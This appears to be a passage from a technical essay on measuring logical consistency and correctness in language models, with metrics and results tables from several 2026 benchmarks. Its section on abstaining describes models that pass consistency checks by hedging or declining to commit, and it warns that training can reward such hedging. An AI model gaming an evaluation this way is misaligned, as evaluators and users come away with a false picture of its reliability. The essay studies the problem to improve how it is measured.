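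The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims, but the rate varied widely between model families. In one set of tests on SimpleQA, the rate averaged 59% for the GPT models and 20% for the Claude models, which more often replied that they could do neither. A conflict may therefore be a stronger warning from one model than from another, and measuring how strong requires some labelled examples.

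Training a model to give opposite replies to the two queries would eliminate these conflicts, but the second query would then add no information. Repairing the answers with a solver avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can give users the repaired answers and still record which ones originally conflicted.

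## Tests that measure consistency and correctness together

Software engineers were testing programs for contradictions long before language models existed, because they often can't tell what a program's right output is. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed using one output to design the next test. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two places in a network of two-way roads and gives its length as 34. Confirming that no shorter route exists is hard in a large network. But the shortest route back must also have a length of 34, and if the tester splits the route at any point, the shortest distances for the two parts must add up to 34. If the program breaks either rule, it contains an error.

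An output known to be right can also lead to a useful test. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and a bug makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. It correctly finds 25 in position 6. The neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, must then be in positions 5 and 7, but when the program searches for them, it finds neither.

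Consistent errors pass these tests too. A route program that doubled every distance would pass both route checks, because doubled distances are still equal in both directions and add up.

Fluri and colleagues applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human. One of their rules is that when a player has only one legal move, the engine should evaluate the position the same way before and after it, because a forced move cannot change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the two evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of 400,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but after that move its estimate was 0%. Increasing the engine's search eightfold reduced the number of failures only by a factor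 of 3 to 6.6.

An engine that called every position a draw would pass all these consistency tests. To learn whether a system is right as well as consistent, a tester needs some questions with known answers.

### Five figures instead of one

Suppose two models each answer 100 question families. Model A gets every answer right in 60 families, gives wrong but consistent answers in 35 and contradicts itself in 5. For model B, the numbers are 75, 5 and 20. Model A is more consistent (95% against 80%), but model B has higher joint accuracy (75% against 60%). A tester without an answer key could measure only consistency and would choose model A.

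Model B is also better for a user who discards contradictory answers. Of its 80 remaining families, 75 (94%) are entirely right, compared with 60 of 95 (63%) for model A.

Five figures together avoid this mistake:

- **Base accuracy** is the share of base questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Consistency** is the share of families without a contradiction, or one minus the violation rate.
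- **Joint accuracy** is the share of families in which every answer is right.
- **Consistent errors** are families in which the model answers every question without contradicting itself but gets at least one wrong.
- **Abstentions** are families without a contradiction in which the model declines to answer at least one question that has a definite answer.

Consistency is the sum of the last three figures, so a tester can see what makes up a high score. The table also includes model C, which replies "I don't know" to everything. The base accuracies assume that the first answer is right in 4 of model A's 5 contradictory families and in 16 of model B's 20.

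| Figure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 64% | 91% | 0% |
| Consistency | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Joint accuracy | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Consistent errors | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Abstentions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When a question asks what follows from given premises, "cannot be determined" is a claim about those premises. A model therefore contradicts itself if it answers "cannot be determined" to one version of a question and "yes" to an equivalent version. "I don't know" is not a claim about the premises, so it cannot contradict another answer. If the model wrongly answers "cannot be determined" to every version, the family of versions counts as an abstention.

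Joint accuracy also depends on family size. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every answer right in 94% of two-question families but only 86% of five-question families. Scores from benchmarks with different family sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

### Results on families with known answers

Gu and Chen's benchmark, Controlled Reformulation Testing, has 350 families of five questions each. The families come from templates and cover seven kinds of reasoning, such as nested negation and inferences about "all" and "some". Gu and Chen checked the questions and labels by hand and tested the models in April 2026.

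The last three columns of the table show joint accuracy, the share of families in which a model got both the base question and the named version right. "High effort" means the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Base accuracy | Joint accuracy | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
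| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

Gu and Chen do not report consistency separately from correctness, but their figures give a range for it. If a family contains no contradiction and its base answer is right, every answer in it must be right, so a consistent family with any wrong answer must have a wrong base answer. GPT-5.4-mini got only 1.1% of the base questions wrong, so between 60.3% and 61.4% of its families were consistent, and nearly all the families it failed contained contradictions. For GPT-5.4 at high effort, the range is 86.6% to 93.7%.

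The gap for GPT-5.4-mini also shows that the rewritten questions were harder for it than the base questions. If its errors had been independent and equally rare on all five versions, its joint accuracy would have been about 95%.

The passive-voice questions are a control because they change the wording but not the logic, as when "Is the ground wet?" becomes "Is the ground made wet?" GPT-5.4-mini did 26 points better on these than on the contrapositive questions, so rewording alone does not explain its failures. Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes cause most of the inconsistency, but this does not hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as badly on the passive questions as on the contrapositive ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passive questions. Some of the negated questions, such as "Is the ground not wet?", have the same ambiguity as the albatross question.

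*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, a benchmark with 493 sets of logically related questions (1,904 questions in total). GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the 18 models tested. It answered 83.0% of the individual questions correctly, but its set-level consistency was 46.7%.

That gap may be weak evidence of logical inconsistency. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer in it is right, some gap is inevitable. The sets contain 3.9 questions on average, and a model that is right 83% of the time with independent errors would get every answer right in about 49% of sets, close to the observed 46.7%. Reporting contradictory sets separately from consistently wrong ones would show how much of the gap comes from contradictions.

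The same work tests a repair method that finds and corrects contradictions between a model's answers. Across 17 models, it raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 points and individual accuracy by 2.8 points. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger gain in consistency from using a solver. On 390 groups of questions about shared premises, the solver raised a set-consistency score from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on individual questions stayed about the same. Joint accuracy may still have risen, because a repair can concentrate the same number of errors in fewer groups. The five figures would show how many of the repaired groups became entirely right and how many became consistent but wrong.

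Testers who use large sets also have to check all the answers together, because three answers can conflict even when any two of them are compatible, as in the sparrow example. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) proves that checking claims in pairs cannot establish that a whole set is consistent. In the worst case, the number of checks needed grows exponentially with the number of claims. The paper's practical method repeatedly divides the set to find the smallest groups of claims that conflict.

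### Abstaining as a way to pass

A model can avoid contradictions by not committing itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measured this on 204 problems from FOLIO, the set of expert-written logic problems. They asked each model separately whether the premises imply a statement and whether they imply its negation. Let p and q be the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions. Their two measures are

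commitment = p + q

violation = p + q − 1, or zero if p + q is below 1

Consistent premises cannot imply both a statement and its negation, so the probabilities a model gives to these two implications should sum to at most 1. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 exceed that limit by 0.5, which is the size of the violation, while 0.4 and 0.4 produce no violation. A model that gave 0.4 to every question would therefore get a perfect consistency score without distinguishing any statement from its negation.

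Mohammad and Hasan therefore also counted how often a model committed to an answer, which required one probability to be at least 0.6 and at least 0.1 above the other.

| Model | Problems with a violation | Problems on which it committed | Accuracy when it committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 100% | 79.4% | 34.6% |
| Phi-2 | 78.9% | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.1% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
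| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.4% | 7.4% | 80.0% |

Qwen2.5 3B is easily the best model when judged on violations alone, but it gave a definite answer on only about 15 of the 204 problems. It gave none for 94% of the true statements, 92% of the false ones and 97% of those that the premises leave open. Whether it gave a definite answer therefore depended very little on whether the premises settled the question.

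Mohammad and Hasan describe a trade-off between consistency and commitment, but part of it follows from their definitions, since they calculate the violation from the commitment. They also treat a commitment of exactly 1 as ideal for every problem, but if the premises leave a statement open, the right answer to both questions is "no", so the ideal commitment is 0. Some of the paper's figures also disagree. The breakdown by label implies that Qwen2.5 3B was right on about 33% of all the problems, but the main results list 38%. The basic warning that a model can learn to hedge if training penalises contradictions but not missing answers does not depend on these details.

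Much stronger models can fail in a similar way. In Gu and Chen's test, GPT-5.4 had the same overall joint accuracy with and without high reasoning effort, but it failed on different types of question. High effort raised its joint accuracy on nested negation from 50% to 94% and lowered it on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. With high effort, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, and the answer key marked every one of those answers wrong. Without high effort, it gave that answer only five times.

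Gu and Chen attribute the change to excessive caution. Another possible explanation is that the model applied formal logic more strictly than the answer key requires. In modern formal logic, "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it does not imply that some unicorns are white. If some of the benchmark's questions require inferring "some" from "all", "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer to them. Gu and Chen did not measure whether independent annotators agreed on the labels.

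Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, also found that models answer "unknown" even when the premises settle the question. Their method asks the model about a statement and its negation, then looks for a pair of labels that can both be right. Suppose the model answers "true" to the statement and "unknown" to the negation. Two consistent pairs, "true" and "false" or "unknown" and "unknown", are equally close to these answers. In such cases the method asks the model narrower yes-or-no questions about what the premises imply. On a formal-logic version of FOLIO, it reduced unnecessary "unknown" answers while still allowing that answer where the premises leave the question open.

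### Rules that are easy to satisfy by chance

Consistency scores also need a baseline for guessing. Random yes-or-no answers satisfy "if P then Q" 75% of the time and the transitivity rule 87.5% of the time, because each rule excludes only one combination of answers. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this with the formula

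ρ = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s is the probability that the model's answers satisfy the rule and s₀ is the probability for random answers. A model at the level of guessing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A raw score of 90% on transitivity looks high, but it gives a ρ of only 0.2.

The study tested twelve models trained only to predict text, using sentences such as "A golden retriever is a ...". It used the probability of the next word, such as "dog" or "mammal", to estimate whether the model treats that word as a plausible continuation. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models in each family satisfied a rule better than chance.

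| Models | Transitivity | Implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million and 12 billion parameters | 81%, 40% | 80%, 45% | 19%, 19% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 8 billion | 53%, 35% | 69%, 50% | 23%, 23% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 76%, 56% | 83%, 64% | 17%, 21% |

The larger models did worse on transitivity and implication, and no model did well on negation. But a model can become less consistent on this measure while assigning higher probabilities to true statements. Suppose "dog" and "mammal" are both true, and a small model assigns each a probability of 0.3. It satisfies the rule "if it is a dog, it is a mammal" with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79, which passes because it is above the 0.75 for guessing. A larger model that assigns 0.9 to "dog" and 0.6 to "mammal" satisfies the rule with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, so it fails even though it assigns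 a higher probability to both true statements.

Something like this happened in the Gemma models, where the general term was on average 0.17 more probable than the specific one in the smallest model and 0.24 less probable in the largest. People more often call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal, so a model that predicts text well may do the same. Richardson and colleagues caution that the results do not mean larger models reason worse overall. More consistent models tended to be more accurate in forecasting studies, but these results show that this pattern cannot be generalised to every rule and every way of measuring probability.

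### Plotting accuracy against agreement

In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026) combine accuracy and stability in a curve. They put the options of each multiple-choice question in ten different orders and count how often the model picks the right one. The curve shows the share of questions the model gets right in at least one order, at least two, and so on, up to the share it gets right in all ten, which is joint accuracy.

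The curve can reverse a ranking based on ordinary accuracy. The table shows results on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. Bio-Medical-Llama-3 is the Llama model in the first row after further training on medical data.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Average over ten orders | Most frequent answer right | Right in all ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.6% | 56.8% | 57.8% | 39.0% |
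| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B | 70.3% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 33.2% |
| MedLlama3 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 40.4% |
| BioMistral 7B | 33.6% | 33.8% | 40.1% | 3.4% |

The medical training raised accuracy on a single attempt by almost 14 points, but it lowered the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order of the options by almost 6 points. Which model is better depends on whether a user can ask several times and take the most frequent answer, or needs a model whose answers don't change when the options are reordered.

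Cavalin and colleagues also summarise each curve in one number, the area under the curve multiplied by a measure of its shape. The area is just the average accuracy over the ten orders, since a question that the model gets right in 8 of 10 orders contributes 0.8 to it.

The curve doesn't show whether a model's errors are consistent, because it counts only right answers. A model that picks the same wrong option ten times gets the same score on that question as one that spreads its ten answers over several wrong options. A check for disagreement would detect only the second model's errors, so a tester should also report how often the wrong answers agree.

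### Recognising contradictions in given statements

Some benchmarks with "consistency" in their names measure a different ability. *LogiConBench* (2026) mainly tests whether a model can reason about contradictions in statements it is given. A program generates both the statements and the correct answers from a network of logical relations. In one task, the model sees between two and five statements, each marked true or false, and judges whether the marks contradict each other. In a harder task, it must list every way to mark the statements without contradiction.

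The best models were right 85% to 95% of the time on the first task. On the second, GPT-5 did best, giving a completely correct list in 34% of cases on average after seeing worked examples. Formatting explains some of the low scores. After Grok 4 Fast saw the same kind of examples, the scoring program could process only 13% to 55% of its answers, depending on the number of statements.

The first task shows again why a single figure can mislead. With five statements and no examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 95.1% of the consistent sets but only 2.4% of the contradictory ones. It labelled almost every set consistent, and its overall accuracy of 49% was no better than guessing.

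Replacing the statements with common-sense or counterfactual ones had little effect on the results, which suggests that the benchmark measures logic more than factual knowledge. But a model could recognise every contradiction in these lists and still contradict itself when it answers related questions in separate conversations. Scores correlated with results on mathematics, coding and other benchmarks, but the comparison covered only 14 models, which differ in general ability, so it does not establish that consistency makes a model better at those tasks.

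### Measuring consistency without an answer key

An answer key lets a test measure correctness, but it can make consistency harder to measure by itself. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, point out that a model's ability to solve the task affects its consistency score. When a model contradicts itself on a statement and its negation, one of the two answers is wrong, so a model that is right 99% of the time can contradict itself on at most 2% of such pairs, while a model that is right 70% of the time can do so on up to 60%. If the first model has the better consistency score, it may be only because it knows more.

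Tsujimura and colleagues measure consistency separately from correctness. They ask multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, then extend the conversation and test whether the model's beliefs still fit together. For example, suppose a model may choose any colour for an imaginary car and chooses red. That choice is not a mistake, but if the model later treats the car as blue, it has been inconsistent, regardless of what it knows about cars.

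Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make their models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved consistency, but the same models also made more logical errors. They conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency do not necessarily go together.

The method cannot measure correctness. When every option is right, a model cannot be consistently wrong, and joint accuracy is meaningless. The test can help explain why a model contradicts itself, but checking whether its factual answers are reliable also requires questions it can get wrong.

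### Testing enforcement itself

All these benchmarks measure a model as it is. To learn whether enforcing consistency makes a model more reliable, researchers have to compare models trained in different ways. A full test would have six parts, and earlier studies have used five of them.

| Part of the test | What it can reveal | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled questions that the rules do not touch | Damage to other abilities | Africa and Mani gave their models the MMLU exam |
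| Held-out rules | Whether consistency spreads beyond the rules used in training | Liu and colleagues trained on "if-then" premises and tested on rewritten ones |
| Shifted data | Whether the gains depend on the training examples | Calanzone and colleagues trained on 7 animals and plants and tested on 85 others |
| Labels for intermediate concepts | Right final answers that rest on wrong concepts | Takemura and Inoue checked how networks read individual digits |
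| Equal training without rules | Gains that come from the extra training alone | Li and colleagues trained a second BERT for as long without logical losses |
| Training on false rules | Whether the truth of the rules matters | None of these studies |

Training without the rules is the most important comparison. Suppose joint accuracy is 60% before training, 66% after equal training without the rules and 74% after training with them. The rules then account for only 8 of the 14 points gained. Africa and Mani used plain self-training as a control for the same reason.

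If training combines rules with labelled facts, the control model should be trained on those facts and the conclusions that follow from them as ordinary labels. The comparison would then separate the benefit of the logical loss from that of the extra information.

Labelled questions that the rules don't cover can reveal harm that a consistency check would miss. If accuracy on them falls while the violation rate improves, the model may have become more consistent by losing other abilities. If accuracy stays the same, any gain is probably limited to questions that the rules cover.

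A tester can hold out some rules by training a model on others and then measuring violations of the held-out ones. A model might train on contrapositives, for example, and then answer questions about transitivity. If violations fall only for the training rules, the model has probably learned those patterns rather than consistency in general. Violations of other rules can also rise, as they did when Paleka and colleagues repaired forecasts using only the negation rule. The tester should also keep all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set, since a model trained on one version may have learned the answer to the others.

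Testing a model on data that differs from its training data can expose rules that hold only in the training examples. A model trained on sparrows and swallows under the rule "all birds fly" could score perfectly on other small birds and fail on penguins. Evaluators should include such exceptions in the test and report the results on them separately. The labels must also come from a source other than the rules, unlike many of the BeliefBank labels.

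If a system derives its answers from intermediate concepts, the tester should score the concepts separately. If 99% of the final answers are right but only 40% of the concepts are, the system is probably using a reasoning shortcut. A shortcut is much less likely when both scores are high on new combinations of concepts.

For the last control, a researcher could exchange the conclusions of the true rules, turning "if it is iron, it is metal" and "if it is a flower, it is mortal" into "if it is iron, it is mortal" and "if it is a flower, it is metal". The false rules would have the same number and form as the true ones and apply equally often. They should also be compatible with one another, since otherwise the training could fail because no model can satisfy them all. The results could follow several patterns:

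- If true rules raise accuracy and false rules lower it, the model is learning what the rules state, and the benefit depends on their truth.
- If both raise accuracy equally compared with no training, the gain probably comes from something else, such as practice with the question format.
- If both reduce violations of their own rules but neither changes accuracy, enforcement has affected only how well the answers fit together.

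The closest published experiments, by Wilson and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, introduced errors into rewards or labels rather than rules. In both, the effect of the errors depended on more than their number, so a test with false rules should also vary which rules are false.

A test should give every version of the model the same families and report the five figures for each. With 350 families, Gu and Chen's joint accuracy of 60.3% has a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction, and more families would narrow it. That margin covers only the choice of questions. Training the same model twice can also produce different results, so each version needs several training runs before a difference of a few points can be attributed to the rules.
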